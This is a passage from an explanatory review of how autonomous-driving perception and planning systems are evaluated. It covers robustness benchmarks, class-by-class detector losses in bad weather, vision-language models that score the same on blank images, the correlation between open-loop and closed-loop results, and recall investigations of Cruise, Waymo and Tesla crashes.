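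A change that makes a model more robust can raise or lower its clean score, so choosing by clean score can mean rejecting the more robust model. Mixing pieces of different scenes during training raised a segmentation model's clean score from 62.8% to 69.2% and cut its relative error on damaged data from 100 to 86. Adding two more techniques, one of which trains the model to cope with missing points, cut the relative error further, to 83.2, but lowered the clean score to 68.1%.

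The review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a set of 27 kinds of damage to lidar and camera data, which its makers applied to three datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. RoboBEV and Robo3D also call their damaged versions of nuScenes "nuScenes-C", so a score under that name may come from any of three tests. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses the set of 27 and reports results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. Its KITTI-C score covers only cars, so it can't show whether a method that is better at finding cars in fog is also better at finding pedestrians.

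### Real weather, class by class

For real weather, the most useful recent comparison comes from Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*. They trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video, and tested them without further training on photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. These are the mAP scores, with the night figures for four of the detectors averaged from their class scores:

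| Detector | Clear | Average of fog, rain, snow and night | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2% | 50.9% | 31.7% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0% | 50.1% | 31.6% |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2% | 43.7% | 25.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9% | 45.0% | 27.8% |
| DETR | 28.0% | 19.2% | 10.4% |

The ranking is the same as in clear weather except that YOLOv8n and Faster R-CNN change places. It holds up better than in most of the simulations, but the comparison includes only five detectors, and DETR's clear-weather score is so low that it would probably come last in any condition. The researchers trained each detector only once, so the tiny night-time difference between the top two isn't evidence that either is better.

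Faster R-CNN keeps 80% of its score in clear conditions, the largest share of any detector tested, and Mahin and colleagues rate it the most robust. YOLO11m keeps only 75% but has a higher mAP than Faster R-CNN in all four conditions. A developer who chose between these two by the share kept would pick the worse detector, much as choosing image classifiers by the smallest gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy favored worse ones.

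In this study, YOLO11m's AP for people fell from 63.9% in clear weather to 57.3% in fog. Its average score across classes was still slightly higher in fog, at 68.8%, because its scores for buses and trucks rose. The fog images contained only 23 buses, so the rise for buses may be chance. The evidence for people is somewhat firmer, because the images contained 238 of them and AP for people fell for all five detectors, by about 9% to 13% in relative terms.

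Other conditions had much more uneven effects. Here are YOLO11m's AP scores by class, with the number of labelled objects in its training images:

| Class | Training objects | Clear | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 83.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| Person | 16,784 | 63.9% | 48.8% | 41.8% |
| Truck | 7,424 | 63.4% | 49.9% | 5.7% |
| Bus | 2,732 | 62.3% | 29.9% | 13.9% |

The night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, so the night scores for those two classes are very uncertain. The rain images give better evidence because they contain 553 trucks and 200 buses. In rain, the detector lost about 6% of its AP on cars and 52% on buses.

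Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences to size, structure and lighting, and suggest that cars hold up because they are large and distinctive. But buses are even larger, so size can't be the whole explanation. Rarity may explain more, since buses are the rarest class in training, at under 2% of the objects. It can't explain everything either, because rain reduced AP by about 21% for trucks and about 24% for people, although people are more than twice as common as trucks in training.

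The two datasets differ in place and camera as well as weather, and buses may look different where the ACDC photographs were taken. Scores for the same detectors on clear-weather ACDC images would have shown how much of the loss comes from the change of place and camera.

These detectors had also never trained on night images. A company that operates at night would normally train on night drives, making night an ordinary condition for its software, and it might also use lidar and radar. These losses are therefore a poor estimate of how much worse a commercial driving system gets after dark. The comparison is more relevant to conditions that a company has unknowingly left out of its training data.

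### Rare classes and hidden groups of pedestrians

If rare classes caught up as detectors improved, a developer could worry less about them. The three YOLO detectors give a small test of this, because they are similar designs with clear-weather scores from 60.2% to 68.2%. These are the differences in AP between cars and buses:

| Detector | Clear | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 23.9 points | 52.1 points | 49.7 points |
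| YOLOv8m | 22.0 points | 48.5 points | 49.8 points |
| YOLO11m | 20.9 points | 48.5 points | 51.3 points |

Detectors with higher clear-weather mAP also do better on buses, in both clear weather and rain. But an 8-point gain in clear-weather mAP goes with a gap only 3 or 4 points smaller in those conditions, and the gap in rain remains more than twice as large as in clear weather. At night the gap doesn't shrink at all, but there are so few buses that this could be chance.

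Buses are still an easy case, because they have their own class and thousands of training examples. The person carrying a mattress has a class but perhaps no similar training examples, and the horse-drawn carriage has neither a class nor similar examples. We can't infer from the bus results how much worse detectors would do on these cases, but the results show that the gap between a common and an uncommon class can more than double when the weather changes. A gap measured in clear weather may therefore greatly understate the problem.

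Performance on groups within a class is harder to assess. Mahin and colleagues give one average score for all people, which could hide much worse results for children or wheelchair users.

To compare such groups, researchers would need labels for them and enough examples of each under similar conditions. Children are shorter than adults, so they fill fewer pixels at the same distance, and a detector might miss them more often just because of that. Comparing children and adults who appear the same size would test whether the detector misses children for other reasons too, but it would understate the danger to children by leaving out the effect of their size. A detector might also miss people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin, but only at night, and averaging day and night results would make that difference look smaller.

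Precision can also hold steady while a detector misses more people. For YOLO11m, 75% of the boxes it labelled "person" were correct in clear weather and 74% at night, but the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%. Its confidence was also well calibrated in all conditions, with an average mismatch between confidence and correctness of about two percentage points or less. However, a missed person has no box and so no confidence score, which means calibration doesn't reflect the almost two-thirds of people that YOLO11m missed at night. Many of them may have been far away, which is one reason the miss rate doesn't translate directly into a crash rate.

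### Models that answer without looking

Developers are trying out vision-language models for explaining driving scenes and choosing actions. These models have learned from far more varied images and text than detectors have, which might help them with rare events. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included some of the RoboBEV researchers, tested twelve of them on questions about driving scenes, using 15 kinds of image damage. Most models' scores hardly changed when the images were damaged, while people did much worse.

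This looked like remarkable robustness until the researchers replaced the images with black ones. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, where guessing would give about 33%, these were some of the results:

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
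| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did as well with no visual information. A model could often guess the answers because the questions gave an object's position and the camera it appeared in, and most traffic goes straight ahead. Xie and colleagues had already rebalanced the answers, because "going straight" made up about 79% of the original dataset's answers to questions about the car's own future movement.

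Qwen2-VL (72B) and GPT-4o scored nearly the same on undamaged images, but only Qwen2-VL's accuracy depended on the image. Comparing accuracy before and after damage would therefore reward GPT-4o for not using the image, and it would also penalise models for admitting uncertainty. When the question mentioned the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 14 points, and models became more likely to say that they couldn't tell. The test counts that answer as wrong, although it could be more useful in a car than a lucky guess.

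The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have some of the same problems. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The best models answered 76% to 78% of the weather questions correctly. When they added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, the models changed their answers only 29% of the time on average. The 29% isn't an error rate, because some answers should stay the same. Fog doesn't remove a traffic light, for example. The models' biases are better evidence of a problem. PaliGemma and SmolVLM were both right on 66.7% of questions overall, but when the correct answer was "yes", PaliGemma was right 68% of the time and SmolVLM only 44%.

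All six models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, whereas object detectors did worse at night. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest this is because actions such as turning on the headlights are usually right at night, so a model can do well by giving the expected answer. Moondream had the largest gap, scoring 80% at night and 37% on clear days.

Whether a model seems to use the image also depends on the questions. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which is designed for driving. On questions from French driving theory tests, artificial glare, fog, blur and blocked lenses changed accuracy by about two percentage points at most. On questions about particular objects in nuScenes scenes, glare had a much larger effect:

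| Model | Clean | Fog | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 50.0% | 47.4% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5% | 42.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 40.6% | 29.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 35.2% | 29.8% |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3% | 37.7% | 36.4% |

The losses suggest that most of these models use the picture when a question requires it. The two best models on clean images remain the top two under glare, but the order of the other three reverses. Alpamayo-1.5 was the best of the five on these questions and the worst on the driving theory questions, so even the ranking on clean images depends on the choice of test.

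The models' uncertainty was little help in spotting wrong answers. Mammen and colleagues used a score designed to measure whether the picture supports an answer. On the theory questions with clean images, the score had a 49% to 57% chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 50% is a coin toss. On the nuScenes questions, that chance was 67% for Qwen3.5-9B with clean images and 60% under glare. Under glare, the average gap between that model's confidence and its accuracy also grew from about 50 percentage points to 63.

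## Do lower average errors make a driving system safer once it acts?

A miss rate counts every missed object equally, including those that don't affect the drive, so a new detector can lower the rate without removing any dangerous misses. To find out whether the detector makes a car safer, researchers have to look at which objects it misses and for how long, and then at how the car drives with it.

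### Distance, speed and position

One way to measure the danger of a missed object is to work out how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, take this approach. If the object moves at a steady speed, the necessary deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

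where Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in on the object, R is the distance between them and t is the car's reaction time. Here are some invented cases, using the study's reaction time of 0.3 seconds:

| Closing speed | Distance when the car notices | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | 20 m | 1.6 m/s² |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 50 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 20 m | 7.3 m/s² |
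| 15 m/s | 14 m | 11.8 m/s² |

Kaul and colleagues treat required braking below 2 m/s² as safe and above 6 m/s² as an emergency, and they assume a car can brake at no more than 10 m/s². If a car travelling at 54 km/h fails to detect a stationary object until it is 50 metres away, the braking will be somewhat uncomfortable for the passengers. If it doesn't detect the object until 14 metres away, it can't stop in time. The formula also assumes that the object is in the car's path. If the object is well to one side and stays there, the car doesn't need to brake.

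The road surface can also affect how dangerous a missed object is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) describes a metric that checks for possible collisions over a period 10% longer than the car needs to stop. A car at 15 m/s that can brake at 7.5 m/s² stops in 2 seconds, so the check covers 2.2 seconds. If snow cuts its braking to 2.5 m/s², the check covers 6.6 seconds and includes objects much farther away. Bad weather can therefore make misses both more dangerous and more common, but a miss rate measured in snow reflects only how common they are.

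### Misses that last

Suppose a detector examines ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person ten times in a row is one in 100 billion billion. Nearly all misses would last a tenth of a second, and software that tracks objects from one image to the next can fill the gap.

Now suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in every image and always sees the other 99. Its miss rate is still 1%, but it fails to see that one person for the whole second, during which a car at 54 km/h travels 15 metres. Real detectors fall somewhere in between. The next table keeps the miss rate at 1% and varies the chance that a miss in one image continues into the next:

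| Chance that a miss continues | People missed in all ten images, per million |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | Practically none |
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 3,900 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

A driving system tends to keep missing an object for as long as the cause of the miss is present. A stray reflection may be gone by the next image, but a person carrying a mattress looks just as unfamiliar in every image. Errors on unfamiliar objects are therefore likely to last longer than most ordinary errors, which makes them more dangerous even if they are equally frequent.

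It also means a falling average can be misleading. Suppose 0.9 percentage points of the detector's 1% miss rate come from brief, independent misses and 0.1 from people it never detects. Removing all the brief misses cuts the miss rate tenfold, but the detector still misses one person in 1,000 for the full second.

Long misses do occur in recorded data. Kaul and colleagues describe a detector that missed a vehicle almost straight ahead for about 16 seconds. In another scene, it missed the vehicle in front for 38 consecutive labelled frames, or about 19 seconds. Some of these misses may be less serious than they sound, because the study also counts a detection as a miss if it is more than 2 metres from the object's true position. A planner might cope much better with a misplaced car than with an undetected one.

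### Scores weighted by danger

Kaul and colleagues applied their measures to three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded drives. For each missed object, they recorded the hardest braking the car would have needed during the miss. For each phantom (a detection of an object that wasn't there), they estimated how much speed the car would lose by braking for it. They also calculated how sharply the car would have to steer to avoid a collision.

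Between 65% and 93% of the perception errors fell below the study's thresholds for being critical, meaning they would have made little difference to the drive. A developer could therefore remove many of them without making the car noticeably safer.

The study's count of critical errors is much less reliable. Its first step ignores lanes and keeps any object that could reach the self-driving car, given limits on how fast both can accelerate or turn. As a result, about 90% of the missed cars on nuScenes that were counted as requiring critical braking were outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check, which projects each vehicle along a single path, cut the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47. This check may overlook collisions that a later turn would cause, so the true number could be higher. The researchers recommend their scores for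 finding cases to examine, not for certifying a system as safe.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines how soon a collision could happen with how badly it would injure people. Its score for object detection gives the worst miss 16 times the weight of an ordinary one and the second worst 4 times, which makes it hard for many good detections to make up for one terrible miss. In one simulated scene, a car approached an intersection and failed to detect the vehicle about to hit it from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system detected most of the other objects.

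This shows that a standard score can fail to reflect a critical miss, but not how often real detectors make one, because Gamerdinger and colleagues used a statistical simulation of a detector to create the errors they wanted to study. They also report that standard scores and safety scores agree in most scenarios.

Neither study shows that a car would crash less if its detector had a better safety score. No detector in either study controlled a car, so the results don't show whether the planner would have braked despite a detection error, or whether the tracker would have kept track of an object the detector missed. To find out, researchers have to test the detectors while the software is driving.

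### From recorded drives to simulated driving

Open-loop testing compares a system's outputs with a recording of a human driving. The outputs don't affect the next image, which comes from the recording. In closed-loop testing, the outputs steer the vehicle, usually in a simulator, so they change the images the system receives next.

Errors can add up in a closed loop. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s and its heading is always wrong by one degree. If the error alternates between left and right, the car wobbles slightly around the correct path. If the error is always to the left, the car drifts 26 centimetres a second and is 1.3 metres off course after five seconds. An open-loop test that averages the size of the errors gives both systems the same score.

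After a car drifts, its network receives views that rarely occur when an expert drives. These views are out-of-distribution for a network trained only on the expert's drives, so the network's own small errors can create a distribution shift.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks by imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions. They saved versions during training and had each drive 25 trips in CARLA, a driving simulator, in a town and weather that were new to it. Among the half of these versions with the lowest steering errors, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, ignoring the sign (lower error should go with better driving). Leaving out the worse half probably lowered the correlation, but developers usually have to choose among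 reasonably good models.

Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. One large error in a turn hardly changes an average taken over hours of mostly straight road. Codevilla and colleagues found that a network tested on real driving video was 78.0% accurate overall but only 32.4% accurate in turns.

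The correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.77 when the researchers added test images from two cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a car sees after it has strayed from the expert's path, so errors on them are a better indicator of whether it can recover.

They also simulated twelve cases in which a developer chooses among two to four networks. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in six of them, while choosing at random would have been right about four times. Choosing instead by the share of images on which the steering error exceeded a tenth of the expert's steering angle identified the best driver ten times.

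#### Later correlations

That score did less well in a harder test by Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. They tested 82 variants of a driving network on 36 busy CARLA routes and graded the driving with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

They then proposed giving more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off and recorded how much its answers varied. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with about 0.61 for the best earlier measure. This comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because it combines several kinds of error with weights that the researchers optimised. They also tested small robotic vehicles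 in the real world. On the longer outdoor routes, plain error in steering and speed correlated more strongly with the driving score than the uncertainty-weighted version did.

The best evidence that ordinary scores do predict driving comes from Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They connected 16 lidar detectors to the same planner and ran each on the same set of CARLA routes. Detectors with better standard scores drove better and had fewer collisions:

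| Study | Models | Open-loop score | Closed-loop result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | 45 | Squared steering error, front camera | Trips completed | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | 45 | Squared steering error, three cameras | Trips completed | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Share of large relative steering errors | Driving score | 0.56 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Uncertainty-weighted error | Driving score | 0.69 |
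| Schreier and colleagues | 16 | nuScenes detection score | Driving score | 0.85 |
| Schreier and colleagues | 16 | nuScenes detection score | Collisions | 0.91 |
| Schreier and colleagues | 16 | Average precision, nearby objects count more | Collisions | 0.96 |

The last row is evidence for weighting errors by danger, because ordinary average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with collisions. But not every sensible weighting helped. Schreier and colleagues also measured how far each detector's errors changed the planner's chosen path. This measure's correlation with collisions was at most 0.77, although it seems closer to safety than counting boxes.

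Correlations may not be this high elsewhere, for three reasons. All 16 detectors used the same planner, which received perfect information about its lane and the traffic lights. Eight of the detectors were half-trained versions of the other eight, so the differences in quality were large and easy to detect. The researchers also calculated the detection scores from the same drives in which they counted collisions, so if a detector missed a car and the vehicle hit it, that miss also lowered the detection score. When a developer scores detectors on a separate set of recordings, the scores don't include the misses that led to collisions.

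With only 16 detectors, a measured correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.95. That is enough to conclude that systems with better detectors tend to drive better in this simulator, where collisions are common enough to count. It provides little evidence about the collisions that remain once a system is good enough for public roads.

### Planners that extrapolate their own motion

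A planner can also score well on open-loop tests without using any information about the road. Most driving is uneventful, so a car's current speed and direction predict very well where a human driver will take it over the next few seconds.

A planner can score well by simply extending the car's current motion, as an invented test of 100 recorded scenes shows. Every scene starts with a car travelling at 10 m/s. In 95 scenes, the driver continues at that speed and covers 30 metres in three seconds. In the other five, a pedestrian steps out and the driver stops after 12.5 metres. The planner is exactly right in 95 scenes and wrong by 17.5 metres in five, so its average error is 0.875 metres. A second planner that stops for every pedestrian, but is always a metre off, has an average error of 1 metre. The first planner has the lower average error, but it would hit all five pedestrians if it were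 driving.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports a similar finding on nuScenes, where planners could match the best open-loop results using only information about the car's own motion, called "ego status". The paper attributes this partly to an imbalance in the dataset and concludes that a safety-critical system should not rely on ego status alone.

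A planner that relies on the car's past motion is using a spurious correlation, like an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them. On recorded drives, past motion reflects what a human driver saw and did, so it helps predict the human's next move, but when the planner is driving, past motion reflects only the planner's own earlier decisions. A network that has learned to continue its past motion may keep driving towards an obstacle or stay stopped after a light turns green.

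The early CARLA study couldn't have revealed this problem with speed. Codevilla and colleagues gave their networks the car's speed as an input but let them only steer, while the expert's system controlled the throttle and brakes. A network could not cause a crash by failing to slow down, so the weak correlation they found came from steering errors alone.

### Displacement in unusual scenes

Current planners are far better than those of 2018, but researchers still often score them by how far their paths are from an expert's. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. For each scene, people compared the planner's path with a human expert's and judged whether the planner had introduced an additional threat. The researchers then classified the threats into 32 types, using AI models and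 further human review.

| Planner | Average distance from the expert's path | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The closer a planner stayed to the expert on average, the more often it added threats. With only three planners, this ordering would occur by chance one time in six, and the two that stayed closest differ in average distance by only 2 centimetres. Still, the comparison shows that a small average distance doesn't guarantee a low threat rate. A path a metre to one side of the expert's may be harmless, while a path a metre to the other side may lead into a cyclist.

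Sun and colleagues found that scenes in which a given planner strayed farther from the expert were more likely to contain a threat. The relation was stronger when they measured distance over five seconds instead of three, and weaker when they compared different planners.

The 65% figure is based on human judgements about what might happen, so it is not a crash rate. Many of the threats were poor driving, such as unnecessary manoeuvres. The three researchers who labelled Poutine's paths agreed with one another fairly well, but two annotators from outside the project, whom the team had not trained in the same way, were less consistent.

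Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses. Sun and colleagues point out that a planner may speed up when it should yield and still avoid a collision in simulation, for example because the simulator makes other road users give way. The same behavior would be dangerous in real traffic. Closed-loop results are therefore better evidence than open-loop results only to the extent that simulated road users behave like real ones.

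### Do larger driving models become safer?

Waymo's research suggests that training larger models to reduce open-loop error is worthwhile. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes to predict how a Waymo car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. They trained the models on data from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers.

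As the researchers increased training compute, the models' prediction loss fell along a power law, with each tenfold increase cutting the reducible part of the loss by the same proportion. Standard open-loop measures also improved and, more importantly, the models drove better in closed-loop simulation.

This is strong evidence that open-loop and closed-loop results are related, and it is compatible with the weaker correlations in other studies. Baniodeh and colleagues compared models of one design trained on the same kind of data, so a lower loss probably means that a model has learned more about traffic. Codevilla and colleagues varied the training data and method as well as the design, so two networks could reach the same error by learning different things.

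The evidence doesn't cover rare misperceptions, because these models work from a list of detected objects rather than from camera images. Other software detects the objects and supplies their positions and speeds, and the models also receive the road layout and the traffic lights. If that software misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from the prediction model's input, and a larger model can't correct the omission.

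Severe events of any kind are also scarce in the data. The recordings cover 5.6 million miles, in which ordinary drivers would have about 12 police-reported crashes and 0.08 deaths at average US rates. Waymo's safety drivers may well have had fewer. A model can learn to avoid crashes without seeing any, since the recordings include people driving safely through construction zones and around emergency vehicles. But it may need far more data to learn to handle unusual hazards than common ones. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for a given amount of training computation, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and is trained on more data. They suggest driving models need the extra examples to learn less common behaviour.

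A smooth overall trend could also hide a lack of progress on severe failures. Suppose a simulated car has 995 minor failures and 5 severe ones per million miles. Each tenfold increase in computation halves the minor failures and leaves the severe ones unchanged:

| Training computation | Minor failures | Severe failures | Total | Total if both kinds halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 995 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
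| 10× | 498 | 5 | 503 | 500 |
| 100× | 249 | 5 | 254 | 250 |
| 1,000× | 124 | 5 | 129 | 125 |

The last two columns would look almost identical on a graph, although severe failures have fallen by seven-eighths in one case and haven't fallen at all in the other. A developer would have to plot severe failures separately and, because there are only five per million miles, would need many millions of simulated miles to see whether they were falling.

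## What do investigations and recalls show about the worst driving misperceptions?

Severe failures on real roads are scarce, but some leave a detailed public record. In the United States, companies report safety defects in their driving software to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in recall reports. For driverless taxis, a "recall" usually means that the company installs new software on cars it already owns. The company writes the report itself, and its engineers know best what went wrong, but the company also has an interest in calling the problem rare.

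### Six documented cases

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus. The Robot Report gave the car's speed as about 10 miles per hour. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) attributes the collision to a wrong prediction of how the bus would move.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck several minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley, which led to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between Waymo cars and chains, gates and similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes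 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones.

The remaining case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while a human driver stays responsible. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. One of them caused the only death on record in the six cases.

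| Case | Part that erred | Rare, or rarely combined? | Earlier, milder errors | What the repair changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, bus | Prediction | Rare combination: the rear of a bus hid its front just before the bus braked | No other collisions; nothing on near misses | New software, details not given |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Prediction | Rare in itself | None mentioned | New software, details not given |
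| Waymo, utility pole | Perception's estimate of damage, with a gap in the map | Rare combination of four conditions | Collisions with other stationary objects, perhaps for other reasons | Response to poles; road edges added to the map |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Detection or response | Neither | Yes, and Waymo was already working on them | New software, details not given |
| Waymo, construction zones | Recognition, priorities or both | Neither | Six entries in Phoenix before seven near San Francisco | Recognition, priorities and speed, plus operating procedures |
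| Tesla, poor visibility | Detection of poor visibility and, in some crashes, of the vehicle ahead | Neither | Unclear, because Tesla's crash data are incomplete | Detection of poor visibility |

### Objects the cars had already detected

In at least three of the six cases, the car had detected the object it hit. Cruise's car had detected both sections of the bus. Waymo's cars had detected the pickup but mispredicted its path. Waymo blamed this on the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck.

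The utility pole is a stranger case. Waymo's perception software gave it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, which should be high for a pole and low for a plastic bag. *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post, argues that the software had even classified it correctly as a utility pole. Three other conditions had to hold for the crash to happen. The pole stood within the road, with no hard road edge on the map to separate it from the drivable surface. It was in the car's intended path, and nothing else near it was something the car would have avoided.

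Some of Waymo's other recalls follow the same pattern. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), for example, concerns cars that could detect a flooded lane on a fast road and slow down for it, but not stop. None of these reports describes unstable classification, a known problem in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe.

The detector hadn't missed anything in these collisions, so a lower miss rate would not have prevented them. This is evidence against the claim that severe driving errors have the same causes as ordinary detection errors. Severe errors could still be related to ordinary errors in prediction or planning, which the reports don't measure.

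The bus and pickup crashes are both consistent with a failed assumption about how joined vehicles move, though neither company has said whether a network learned the assumption or a programmer wrote it. The pole crash probably also involved a failed assumption, since the software seems to have relied on the map to keep cars away from poles. But Waymo hasn't explained the pole's low damage score, which could have been an ordinary misjudgement that usually does no harm because the map compensates for it.

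The collisions with gates and chains look like an ordinary error that kept recurring. Waymo had identified the problem internally before NHTSA asked about it, and the 16 collisions injured nobody. The cause is unclear because Waymo says the cars may have failed to detect the barriers or responded to them wrongly.

The cause of the construction zone entries is similarly undetermined. Waymo says its vehicles entered the zones near San Francisco because they gave too much priority to other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction. The first would be a failure of a rule or a learned preference, and the second could be an ordinary perception error.

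### The bus that hid its own front

An articulated bus has two sections with a flexible joint between them. Cruise's car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop in front of it. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software continued to predict the motion of the hidden front section, and wrongly predicted that it was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

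Tracking hidden objects is usually helpful, but here it apparently led the software to give more weight to its prediction about the hidden part of the bus than to the motion of the visible part.

A software release on January 12, 2023, ten weeks before the crash, introduced the fault. Cruise has not published how that release scored on ordinary tests, but it could have been an improvement on average. Suppose better memory for hidden objects prevents 100 late reactions per million miles but adds one, behind an articulated bus. The total would fall by 99, so a test that counted late reactions would show a large improvement despite the new failure.

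Three years later, a Waymo car made nearly the opposite mistake. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises a recall report about a crash on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car drove forward and crashed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) is shorter but also mentions the hidden officer.

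Cruise's software kept using an expectation that was no longer true, and Waymo's seems to have dropped an instruction that still applied. Correcting one of these errors by making the software rely more or less on earlier information could therefore cause the other. Cruise updated its software within two days and concluded that the same scenario would not recur. It did not describe the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update improved how the software handled hidden objects in general or only articulated vehicles.

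### Glare, dust and the missing warning

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Because glare or dust can blind a camera, Tesla also added a system, similar in purpose to an OOD detector, that is supposed to identify poor visibility and warn the driver.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

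The two failures are unlikely to be independent, because the same glare can cause both. The warning may then add little protection, like a second detector that makes the same errors as the first.

Among the six cases, Tesla's crashes are the best candidate for an ordinary error that poor visibility makes more frequent. NHTSA describes the conditions as common, and a camera system that occasionally misses a vehicle in good light would probably miss more in glare. Confirming this would require FSD's miss rates in clear weather and in glare, which are not public. In July 2026, NHTSA was still requesting basic figures from Tesla. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust the warning system's training and test data contain, and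 how often that system gave false alarms or missed poor visibility.

The letter also asks whether various public statements about FSD are accurate. In one, Tesla noted that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". Driving that far makes a Tesla more likely to meet a rare hazard, but it doesn't ensure that the software will learn to handle the hazard or that anyone at Tesla will find the recording. According to NHTSA, limitations in Tesla's data and labels prevented a uniform search even for crashes with FSD engaged, which may have led to under-reporting.

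Tesla began work on an update to the warning system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Making such a system more sensitive also makes it warn or brake more often when nothing is wrong. In its letter, NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether the changes caused more misses. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

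### Repairs without proof

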